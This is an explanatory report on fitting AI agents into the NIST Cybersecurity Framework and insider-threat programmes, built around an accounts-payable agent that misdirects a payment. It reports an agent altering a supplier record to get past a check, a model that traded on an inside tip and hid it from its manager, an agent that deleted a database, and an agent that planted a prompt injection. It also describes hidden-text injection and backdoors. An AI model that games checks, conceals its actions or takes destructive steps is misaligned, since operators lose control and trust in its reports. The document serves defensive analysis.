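# Applying the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to insider threats from AI systems

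## What are the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and an insider threat?

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary list of security outcomes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, publishes for organisations of every size and sector. Organisations use it to assess how well they protect their computer systems and data, and to plan improvements. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation. The harm can be deliberate, as when a bookkeeper pays a supplier that does not exist, or accidental, as when an engineer leaves a laptop full of customer records on a train.

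Defences against insiders were developed with people in mind. Organisations now also give logins to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and credentials to take a series of actions toward a goal. An agent with access to the payment system can send money to the wrong place, much as an employee can. Whether the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) covers that risk depends a good deal on what kind of document it is.

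### How the framework works

NIST released version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework on 26 February 2024 (NIST, 2024). Earlier versions had the title *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, but version 2.0 is for any organisation, whatever its size or technical skill. Adoption is voluntary unless a government requires it.

The main part of the document is a list that NIST calls the Core. It has six functions, each named with a verb. The functions divide into 22 categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is a single outcome with its own code.

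| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy, roles, oversight, and risks from suppliers | 6 | 31 |
| Identify | What the organisation owns and relies on, and the risks to it | 3 | 21 |
| Protect | Safeguards for access, data, platforms and networks, and staff training | 5 | 22 |
| Detect | Monitoring, and analysis of suspicious events | 2 | 11 |
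| Respond | Managing, investigating, containing and reporting incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Recover | Restoring systems and keeping people informed meanwhile | 2 | 8 |

NIST draws the functions as a wheel with Govern at the centre, because an organisation's strategy and appetite for risk shape what it does under the other five. Work under Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect goes on all the time, and Respond and Recover have to be ready before anything goes wrong, so the functions are not steps to complete in order.

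The subcategory PR.AA-05 is a fairly typical outcome. The letters place it under Protect, in the category for identity management, authentication and access control. To achieve it, an organisation should set out access permissions in a policy, enforce them and review them. The permissions should also "incorporate the principles of least privilege and separation of duties". Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the person who enters a supplier's bank details should not also be able to release the payment.

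PR.AA-05 describes an outcome and leaves the method open. A hospital might achieve it with hundreds of carefully separated job roles, while a five-person firm might use a one-page list. The specific safeguards an organisation picks are called controls. For these, NIST refers readers mainly to its catalogue SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which includes separation of duties (AC-5) and least privilege (AC-6). NIST connects the two documents through Informative References, which are online mappings from each CSF outcome to passages in standards, regulations and other guidance. The match is loose, and NIST notes that a given control may be only one of many references that a single subcategory needs.

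So an organisation can accept an outcome in full and still choose controls that do not achieve it. But this looseness also lets NIST keep an outcome's wording for years while it updates the mappings and examples beneath it. NIST says it revises the framework itself infrequently to keep it stable.

An organisation applies the Core by writing profiles. A Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves and how well. A Target Profile records the outcomes it aims for, given the changes it expects, such as new technology. The organisation compares the two to find gaps, then writes an action plan to close them. Under PR.AA-05, for instance, a company might note that it reviews staff permissions every year but has never reviewed those of its software accounts, set a target of quarterly reviews for both, and give someone a deadline. An organisation can also grade the rigour of its risk management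 on four tiers, from Partial, where people handle risks case by case, to Adaptive, where they adjust continuously to what they learn.

An organisation can base its profile on a Community Profile, a ready-made baseline for one sector, technology or type of threat. NIST has been working on one for AI. But each organisation sets the scope of its own profile, so two banks can both follow the CSF faithfully while only one covers its AI agents.

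In principle the framework covers those agents, because NIST states that the functions, categories and subcategories apply to AI systems as well as to cloud and mobile ones. No category in the Core is about insiders, and the closest outcomes are spread across three functions: ID.RA-03, on identifying and recording internal and external threats; DE.CM-03, on monitoring what personnel do and how they use technology; and GV.RR-04, on including cybersecurity in human resources practice. SP 800-53 addresses insiders more directly, with a control (PM-12) for running an insider threat programme. An organisation has to look outside the CSF for a definition of an insider.

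### What counts as an insider threat

NIST's glossary entry for *insider threat* is of limited help to a private company. NIST took it from a 2015 glossary for national security systems, and it refers to harm "to the security of the United States". Two broader definitions suit ordinary organisations better.

One definition of an insider threat comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that advises on protecting critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to do harm. The definition is broad enough to cover contractors, vendors, a repair person with a badge, and even someone who only knows the company's pricing or plans.

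The other comes from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insider cases since 2001. In *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define the threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorised access to critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. Critical assets include people and buildings as well as data and machines. The guide distinguishes insider threat from insider risk, which is how likely such an event is and how much damage it would do.

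The CISA and CERT definitions both cover unintentional harm and people who have left the organization, which people outside the field tend to miss. Both also describe an insider as a human being ("any person" for CISA and "an individual" for CERT), which is why people dispute whether an AI agent can be an insider.

Practitioners often sort insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. A malicious insider intends to do harm or to profit. A negligent insider knows the rules and ignores them, or is careless. In a compromised case, an outsider takes over an insider's account, typically by stealing a password, and acts under that person's name. Morey Haber, chief security advisor at the security vendor BeyondTrust, uses these categories in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) and adds that many ransomware campaigns now begin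 with compromised credentials.

CISA classifies insider threats differently. It separates intentional threats from unintentional ones, which it divides into negligence and accidents. It also includes collusive threats, where an insider works with an outside criminal, and third-party threats from contractors and vendors. It has no category for compromised insiders. Under its scheme, an employee who opens an infected attachment is an accidental insider, and the person who then takes over the account is presumably simply an attacker. This difference affects who is supposed to notice the threat. Rex Booth, SailPoint's security chief, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. BeyondTrust and SailPoint both sell identity management products, so they have a commercial interest in that view, though it is hard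 to fault as a description of what a log shows.

It is unclear how common insider incidents are. Gardner and colleagues draw on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents, but it includes only cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. It therefore omits incidents that companies concealed or never noticed, and every defendant in it is human. Surveys cover a wider range of incidents but are less reliable. In a 2017 US survey that Gardner and colleagues cite, respondents attributed 20% of electronic crime events to known or suspected insiders, and 30% of respondents thought that insider attacks did more damage than outside attacks.

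Gardner and colleagues describe an insider threat programme, which they call an insider risk management programme, as a set of capabilities and resources for preventing, detecting and responding to insider incidents. Much of the work is technical. Staff identify critical assets, restrict access to them, establish what normal network activity looks like, and combine records from several sources to find departures from it. Much is also ordinary personnel management. The guide's 22 practices include watching for worrying behaviour from hiring onward, structuring work to reduce stress and mistakes, and having a thorough procedure for when someone leaves.

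Because of that mixture, the IT department cannot run such a programme alone. Gardner and colleagues want managers, human resources, lawyers and physical security to take part along with the technical staff. CISA recommends much the same combination in an infographic for critical infrastructure operators and state and local governments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*.

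This guidance has only begun to cover AI. On 9 September 2026, CISA revised its main Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for the first time since 2020. The new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*, but does not assess AI's part in insider incidents more broadly.

### AI agents and "super intelligence"

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, the model needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls them, such as searching a mailbox or filling in a form. The software returns each result to the model, which produces the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

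The agent needs a credential to use a tool on a company's systems. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a request comes from an account with permission. An account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person is called a non-human identity. Companies had these long before AI, for software such as backup programs. A backup program runs the same routine every night, but an agent's next step depends on what it has just read.

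Prompt injection exploits that dependence. Someone plants an instruction in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an attachment, and the model treats it as if it came from the operator. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. An agent that follows a planted instruction is a hijacked agent.

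Anyone looking for US government guidance on AI systems now also has to search for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The date and title are well attested, but the order's number, 14434, comes from a single trade site (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). The order directs executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Its stated reason is that federal terms should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

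The new term does not indicate how capable a system is. Under the order, SI covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so even a simple program that sorts invoices qualifies. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Statutes keep the old wording for now, though the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI. Agencies don't have to revise older documents either, so CSF 2.0 still refers to AI. New documents use the new term. For example, ExecutiveGov reports that the publishers of federal guidance on agents that act without instruction include NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the National Security Agency's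 Super Intelligence Security Center.

### An agent in accounts payable

A mid-sized manufacturer might use an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads a shared mailbox and picks out the supplier, amount and bank account from each invoice. It compares these with the purchase order and the supplier's record, then prepares a payment in the accounting system. Someone in finance later looks over the list of prepared payments and releases them.

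The agent has its own accounts for the mailbox and the accounting system. It can prepare payments but not release them, a control known as separation of duties. It can also edit supplier records, because the finance team no longer wanted to enter new details by hand when suppliers changed banks. One Friday, $40,000 that the company owes a valve maker goes to someone else's bank account.

An employee may have steered the agent. For example, a clerk who is allowed to give it instructions tells it that the valve maker has a new bank and gives it the number of an account she controls. The agent updates the record and prepares the payment, steps that a person would have carried out in older versions of this fraud. This is insider misuse, in which a person with legitimate access uses the organisation's AI against its rules or interests.

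In other cases, nobody inside the company did anything wrong. A criminal sends an invoice that looks like the valve maker's, with an instruction in white text on the white page to update the bank details before paying. The clerk would never see the instruction, but the agent reads it and complies. The result resembles a compromised account, except that the criminal never stole a password, because the agent acted for the criminal using its own credentials in the ordinary way.

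There may also have been no fraud. The finance manager has told the agent to clear every open invoice by the end of the month. The valve maker's invoice fails the check because someone there used an old template with the bank account of a business the valve maker has since sold. The agent should set the invoice aside for a person to look at. Instead it changes the supplier's record to match the invoice, the check passes, and the payment goes on the list. Neither the manager nor any attacker told the agent to change the record, so the change is an uninstructed action.

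The accounting system's entry is the same in each case. It shows that the agent's account changed a bank number and prepared a $40,000 payment. To find out which case occurred, an investigator has to check what the agent had read and what people had told it to do.

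## Does an AI system count as an insider?

Read literally, the CISA and CERT definitions exclude the accounts payable agent because they cover only people. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm. They say the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity".

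With that change, a company could list its agents as insiders, but its defences might still not work on them. Those defences depend on an insider having authorised access, knowledge of the organisation, its trust, intentions of some kind, and a job or reputation to lose, and an agent has only some of these.

### Testing the definition on an agent

The accounts payable agent has authorised access through its own accounts, and CISA lists people with network access among its examples of insiders. Permission limits and account reviews apply to an account whether a person or an AI system uses it.

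But some access controls assume a human user. Under zero trust, a system keeps checking users after they log in instead of trusting everyone inside the network. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, notes that these checks rely on human signals such as a user's location and the condition of their device. An agent logs in once and can work for the rest of the session without producing a signal that prompts another check. Kovalsky works for Netskope, which sells network security products, so he has a reason to stress this gap.

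An AI agent can also have an insider's knowledge of the organisation, but much of that knowledge sits in the documents it can search and any notes its software saves. A clerk who resigns still remembers the supplier list and knows which invoices nobody checks, which is one reason the standard definitions include former insiders. If the company cuts off an agent's access to the documents and deletes the notes, the agent loses most of what it knew, unless someone has also trained the model on company data. Controlling stored copies therefore matters more for an agent than confidentiality agreements do. While it is running, however, an agent can take in far more information than a clerk could. In an earlier RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer predicted that this will make AI insiders better than people at learning to avoid detection. They offered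 little evidence beyond research on deceptive behaviour in some models.

Martin and Mercer describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good intentions or behaviour from someone else. This definition mostly concerns the party doing the trusting, so it can cover trust in an AI system as well as in a person. The finance team made itself vulnerable in this way when it stopped entering suppliers' new bank details by hand. The evidence for trust differs, because an employer can look at an applicant's references and work history, whereas Martin and Mercer would judge an AI system on features such as accuracy, robustness and consistency.

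Intent is harder to apply to an AI system. CISA's definition doesn't require it, since it includes unintentional harm, but other definitions rely on it more. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a preprint, quotes one that the UK's national authority on personnel security used for many years, in which an insider exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access "for unauthorised purposes". To apply that definition to an AI agent, someone has to decide what the agent's purpose was.

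Martin and Mercer give an example of how hard that is. In one experiment, a language model acting as a stock trader received an inside tip and traded on it, although its prompt indicated that management disapproved of insider trading. It then left out the tip when it explained the trade to its manager. A person who did this would be committing fraud. Martin and Mercer say that such behaviour may instead be an unintended result of probabilistic reasoning applied to an ambiguous prompt. They sounded surer in their earlier commentary, writing that AIs "can also cause harm intentionally". But their example was an AI that hostile states or criminals had subverted, and the intention could just as well be the attacker's.

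Several insider controls work by spotting a motive. CISA says that many malicious insiders want revenge for a missed promotion or a dismissal, so insider threat programmes teach managers to notice resentment. An AI agent doesn't hold a grudge, so a programme that relies on such signs will get no warning from it. Limits on what an account can do are a better defence, since they work whatever the motive.

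AI agents differ most clearly from human insiders in accountability. An employee who steals can lose her job or go to prison, and that prospect deters some people. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, and switching it off punishes nobody. Signed policies and disciplinary codes can only influence an agent through a person, so each agent needs a named owner who answers for its permissions and instructions.

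### The argument over the label

Supporters of the insider label start from what security staff can see. According to Technology Decisions' *Why AI agents are a new insider threat for business*, agents work inside the network with credentials the organisation trusts, and their behaviour often looks normal to a security system. The change to the valve maker's bank number fits that description, because it was made by an account with permission to edit supplier records. Tools that look for intruders would have found none, and insider threat programmes exist largely because of that weakness.

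An AI agent can be an insider threat without malice. *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, points out that most insider incidents involve no espionage or malice. If an engineer who leaves a laptop on a train is an insider threat, an agent that sends customer records to the wrong address can be one too.

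Calling AI agents insiders might also draw attention to them. Martin and Mercer say that few personnel security specialists are thinking about AI and few AI experts are thinking about insiders. They aren't surprised that so few cases have come to light, since nobody is looking for them. In their commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, they argue that the basic structure of personnel security would carry over, with checks before granting access, monitoring afterwards, and governance to support both.

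People most readily compare an AI system to an insider when an outsider has hijacked it. In Air Force Times' *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos* (2025), Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, says a successful prompt injection is "like having a spy in your ranks". He thinks organisations cannot fully prevent prompt injection, so they should limit the sensitive data that an AI assistant can reach. This advice depends little on the comparison, since a security team could give it about any vulnerable program.

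The main argument against the label is that an agent is software with an owner. The company chooses it, sets its permissions, writes its instructions and can turn it off. People don't call a backup program an insider when it fails. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga describes an agent as "an identity with credentials", which acts on systems and leaves evidence in logs. That description supports many of the same access and logging controls without implying a motive. Implying one can do harm, because an investigator who expects a spy may look for accomplices when the cause was an old invoice template and a month-end deadline.

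Calling an AI agent an insider can also shift blame away from its operator. PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, lost a production database and its backups when an agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted both. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone to confirm. "Insider threat" fairly describes the damage, but it draws attention to the agent rather than to whoever granted that permission. Vendors also have reasons to favor the term. In the same article, an executive at DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, predicts that AI will become a bigger insider threat.

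Supporters have decent replies to most of these objections. The standard definitions already include accidents, so the word "insider" need not imply a motive. Unlike the owner of a backup program, an agent's owner cannot list in advance every step the software will take, which is a reason to monitor it more like an employee. Employers choose their employees' permissions too. If a bookkeeper could both enter and release payments, an auditor would criticise the company as well as the bookkeeper.

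The reply about blame is only partly right. A bookkeeper who steals bears some of the responsibility, whatever the company did wrong, but when an agent misdirects a payment, all of it has to rest with people and companies, such as the operator, the model's developer or an attacker. It therefore makes sense to include agents in an insider threat programme when deciding what to restrict and monitor. An incident report should name the responsible people or companies as well as the agent, because nobody can hold the agent responsible.

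### The definition of a control incident

US agencies have since defined the problem without using the word "insider". On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued ten voluntary practices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* uses "SI control incident" as its central term. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. National Law Review and The Vanguard USA give the same wording for this definition.

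An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an agent follows a prompt injection, the action counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The same applies to a model with a deliberate backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone has built in and that a particular trigger sets off. The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

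The definition does not depend on what the agent intended. An investigator has to establish what it did, who directed it and which limit it broke. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence systems, similarly argues that people can judge a loss of control without proving that the machine meant to defy anyone. However, its proposed test depends on whether people could have stopped or contained the action in time, whereas an agent can cause a control incident even if someone stops it within seconds.

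The agencies distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident as defined in federal law (44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(2)). A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. An event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's server without instruction, its operator has a control incident, and the other company has an ordinary intrusion to report. But some control incidents involve no attack on a computer. The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties without permission and making unauthorised financial transactions.

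NIST's existing guidance had no obvious place for such events. In slides from May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, NIST computer scientist Alex Nelson (2026) lists the roles that AI can play in an incident as victim or target, deceiver, and "force-multiplier" for attackers or defenders. He marks the victim or target role as fitting the working definition of an incident that NIST shares with CISA, and the deceiver role as falling outside it. None of the roles is that of an agent acting on its own. NIST is now considering a two-part version of its incident response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

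The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They can also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but a manufacturer that uses an agent to handle invoices would be using a definition that the agencies wrote mainly for AI laboratories.

### Applying the definition to the $40,000 payment

If the clerk told the agent to use her own account number, no control incident took place. She may have been speaking for the operator or may have become an adversary, but she directed the change either way. The company has a conventional insider case, with the clerk as the insider.

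The result is the same for the criminal's invoice with hidden text, because the instruction came from an adversarial source. The company still has a cybersecurity incident, since the criminal targeted its accounting system.

The definition does fit the version in which the agent changed the bank number to get an invoice through the check. Nobody directed the change, and it defeated one of the company's controls. The event would arguably still be an incident if someone in finance had spotted the new number and stopped the payment before any money was lost, because the agent would already have compromised the check. It would more clearly be a near-miss if the agent had tried to edit the record and the accounting system had blocked it.

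An action is harder to classify when the instruction behind it is ambiguous. Suppose the finance manager writes, "Fix the valve maker's bank details so this can go out today." She expects someone to confirm the number with the supplier first, but the agent copies it from the invoice. National Law Review says the question is whether the agent departed from its mandate. Here one can answer either way, because the manager asked for the record to be changed but wanted the correct number in it. Treating the edit as instructed seems more sensible, since she asked for it and the remedy is to write clearer instructions. The answer would change if the agent's standing instructions told it to wait for confirmation before changing any bank details, because it would then have broken an explicit limit that the manager had not lifted.

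Her month-end order to clear every open invoice is different because it sets a goal and doesn't mention supplier records. If a goal counted as an instruction to take any step that served it, almost everything an agent did would be instructed, since agents are nearly always working toward some goal.

An agent can also use a permitted tool for a purpose that nobody approved. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. The accounts payable agent has access to supplier records so that it can enter new bank details. Without moving any money, it could use that access to change a supplier's payment terms from 30 days to 60 so that a disputed invoice no longer shows as overdue. The change would pass every permission check, but the definition can still cover it because it includes implicit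 policies and refers to the intended scope of the task.

The answer then depends on whether the action was significant and whether the company can show what scope it intended. Changing one due date probably isn't significant, but changing a few hundred might be. Under the agencies' practices, operators should define each agent's scope of action. A company that hasn't done so will have to argue afterward about an unwritten rule.

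A single event can include both kinds of action. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes an agent that the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing in July 2026. Without being told to, the agent posted a hidden prompt injection on a software project's page to manipulate the developer's own coding agent. If the coding agent had complied, its actions would have counted as instructed, assuming another AI agent can be an adversarial source.

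### Objections to excluding prompt injection

Mitiga's chief operating officer objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for companies that could become victims. Those companies still have guidance, because the ordinary rules for cybersecurity incidents cover a hijacked agent. But if a company's response plan used the definition as its only trigger for dealing with a misbehaving agent, the plan would not cover the invoice with hidden text.

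Another objection is that the exclusion is hard to apply in practice. An expert at BeyondTrust, an identity management company, raises it in an article the company sponsored on BleepingComputer. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic-language report on the article, the expert's reason is that responders often don't know the agent's intent when an incident happens. They have an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. The definition depends on who directed the agent, not on what it intended, but responders often won't know who directed it either.

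Findings from a NIST workshop in May 2026 support the objection. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture a prompt injection. An AI system may also produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, and the cause could remain uncertain long after the emergency is over.

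In the first hour, the finance team should try to stop the $40,000 transfer, suspend the agent's access and preserve its records, whatever caused the payment. They can write "cause undetermined" on the report and classify the event later.

The cause matters more when the company decides what to fix. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* compares incidents that two AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in July and August 2026, and warns that treating them as one problem will lead to the wrong remedy. In the payment example, if investigators find hidden text, they should look for other invoices from the same criminal. If there was no hidden text and no dishonest clerk, they should find out whether the company's other agents also get around checks to meet deadlines. Some fixes help in every case. For example, blocking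 the agent from editing bank details would have prevented all three versions of the loss.

So the objection is right about what responders know, but it doesn't show that the distinction is useless. A bigger difficulty is proving that an agent acted uninstructed. An investigator can show that the agent followed a planted instruction by finding one, but ruling this out means checking every email, web page and attachment that the agent read, and some of those may no longer exist. National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, so an operator that gave its agent too much access may also prefer to blame an attacker.

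Backdoors are even harder to rule out, because the cause may lie in the model's training and leave little trace in what the agent read that day. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave in covertly malicious ways, and later safety training neither detected nor corrected the behaviour. A company that rents its model from a vendor usually cannot inspect how the vendor trained it, so it could report a control incident in good faith when someone had in fact tampered with the model.

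## What happens when an employee misuses the organisation's AI?

The clerk in the payment example who gives the agent her own account number is using AI to commit a familiar kind of fraud. Most misuse of AI at work is more mundane, and much of it isn't dishonest. An employee might paste a contract into a chatbot the company never approved, ask an approved assistant a question and get the answer from a file she wasn't meant to see, or have an agent do something she isn't allowed to do herself.

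Insider threat programmes already have good remedies for unapproved chatbots and improperly shared files. They have more trouble with AI agents, mainly because a log often doesn't show whether the person or the agent acted.

### Pasting confidential data into an unapproved service

Security staff use the term shadow AI for AI services that employees use without their employer's approval. The organisation doesn't own these services, but employees may give them its data. Suppose someone in finance pastes a supplier contract into a free chatbot through her personal account to get a summary. The provider now has a copy of the contract under terms her employer never agreed to. The employer can't search her account or delete anything from it, and she keeps the account when she leaves.

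Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the best measurements of employees' AI use, because its figures describe what people did on work devices, while most others rely on questionnaires. The share of employees who regularly use AI, which Verizon defines as opening an AI service at least once every 15 days, rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Among users, 67% used accounts that did not belong to their company.

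Using a personal AI account doesn't prove that an employee leaked data, since somebody who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in an email counts the same as somebody who uploads a customer list. Records from data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data leaving a company, measure the harm more directly. In Verizon's records of this kind for 2025, shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action, and its share was four times the previous year's. Employees sent source code more often than any other type of data.

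Vendors report more alarming numbers. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites Harmonic Security's finding that 4.37% of prompts and 22% of uploaded files contained confidential company information. An executive at Mimecast, another vendor, used those rates to estimate that 100 employees sending 20 prompts a day would expose about 80 prompts and 400 files daily. The file estimate holds only if every prompt has a file attached.

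In one prominent case, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025, according to a Politico report that Senator Grassley (2026) quoted in a letter. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* cites officials who said the uploads triggered internal security alerts and a Department of Homeland Security review. IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala* (2026) reports CISA's response that he had permission to use ChatGPT with the department's controls in place, and that he last did so under a temporary exception. By that account, he may not have misused it. Existing monitoring detected the uploads, but an alert sent after an upload can't recover the document.

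The CSF handles this reasonably well. NIST's examples for PR.DS-02, the outcome on protecting data in transit, include blocking outbound messages that contain sensitive data and blocking personal email and file-sharing services. A company only has to add chatbots to the list. Encryption alone wouldn't help, because the employee's browser would still send the contract to the wrong company over a secure connection. DE.CM-03, the outcome on monitoring personnel, covers the alerts. An employee can still get around these controls by typing the contract into her own phone, but she could already have leaked it without AI by photographing it.

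Training (PR.AT-01) probably matters more than blocking. In the breaches involving misuse of access that Verizon analysed, convenience was a motive in 60% of cases, money in 33% and a grudge in 4%. A typical convenience case is someone who emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Insider programmes that look for resentment will miss these people. Many such employees would presumably use an approved tool if their employer provided a decent one.

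In *When AI assistants go rogue*, Shepherd argues that bans push the behaviour further out of sight. He is an executive at the software vendor Ivanti and cites its surveys, in which nearly a third of workers who use generative AI hide it from their employers and nearly half of office workers say they have to teach themselves new technology.

### Finding badly shared files with an approved assistant

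An approved assistant often searches with the permissions of whoever is asking. This is sensible if those permissions are right, but in many companies they aren't. Carrier Management (2026) describes ordinary employees whose access rights have grown far beyond their responsibilities. People change roles and keep access to their old folders, or a manager shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company because that was quicker than selecting names.

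The spreadsheet may do no harm for years because nobody knows it is there. Then the clerk asks the assistant what the purchasing manager earns, and it finds the answer in seconds. Her account always had permission to open the file, so no access control has failed. She might also come across the salaries by accident while asking what the company spends on purchasing.

The evidence on how employees could misuse an organisation's AI comes mostly from tests. The insider-risk vendor DTEX tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. According to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*, the agent could reach company documents, email, sales records and any other files on the user's device. The researchers gained this access without exploiting a software flaw. The tests show what an employee could do with such an agent, but not how often employees do it.

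TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to check some software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file for one access token, but the same file held production passwords and credentials for a human resources system. The assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. The engineer hadn't pasted a password anywhere, so a warning against pasting secrets into chatbots would not have prevented the leak. NordLayer, the vendor that found the leak, sells a product for detecting such leaks.

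The remedy predates AI. Under ID.AM-07 an organisation keeps an inventory of its important types of data, and under PR.AA-05 it reviews who can open that data and applies least privilege. PR.DS-01, on protecting stored data, covers moving the passwords somewhere safer. Companies could put this work off while badly shared files were hard to find. Employees can find them easily with an AI assistant, so it makes sense to do the clean-up before switching the assistant on.

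Training is a weaker substitute here. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells people at the university to keep financial records, passwords and personal data out of any folder Claude can access. This is good advice, but each person has to remember it every time, and a clerk can't remove a file someone else has shared with her.

### Telling an agent to do what the employee may not

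The accounts payable agent can edit supplier records. If the clerk can't edit them herself but can instruct the agent to, she has that access in practice, and a review of her own permissions would not reveal this. This also weakens separation of duties, because one person can now have a supplier's bank account number changed and a payment prepared without involving a colleague until the final release.

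To close this gap, the company has to assess the clerk and the agent together. Under PR.AA-05, it could stop the agent from making any change that the person asking could not make herself. It could also have someone else confirm new bank details before they take effect, as auditors have long recommended. This check helps protect the integrity of stored data under PR.DS-01.

An employee may also use an agent to get past a restriction on the agent itself. TechRadar reports a second NordLayer case, in which a company's official connection appeared to keep an AI assistant out of some internal documentation. An employee asked the assistant whether a different kind of access would work, and it did. The company had restricted one route to the documents but left another open. The case is mild, since the employee may well have had the right to read those pages themselves and may only have wanted to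 save time.

DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* also stresses speed. Researchers had the Claude Cowork agent gather sales information into a draft email in one test and package files for transfer in another. The shorter test took 10 minutes and the longer one 24. That leaves little time to intervene, but an employee with a memory stick could also finish in 10 minutes. The agent makes more difference to someone who lacks the skill or patience to collect the material by hand.

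Because a person is behind the misuse, the parts of an insider programme that deal with people still work. The clerk can have a grudge or debts, a colleague can report her, and the company can dismiss her. Verizon recommends reviewing recent activity when someone with access to sensitive data resigns or loses their job, and says this check has caught numerous breaches. It should work just as well on someone who used an agent, if the reviewer can see what the agent did for them.

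### Separating the employee's actions from the agent's

So far the accounts payable agent has had its own accounts, so the accounting system's log records the agent's name but not the clerk's. Many assistants instead use the employee's own access. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) describes an agent that runs on the employee's computer, browses with her logged-in sessions and can send messages as her. Other agents receive a delegated token, a credential that lets software use some of a person's permissions without her password. In both cases, the accounting system receives a valid credential belonging to the clerk and often logs only her name.

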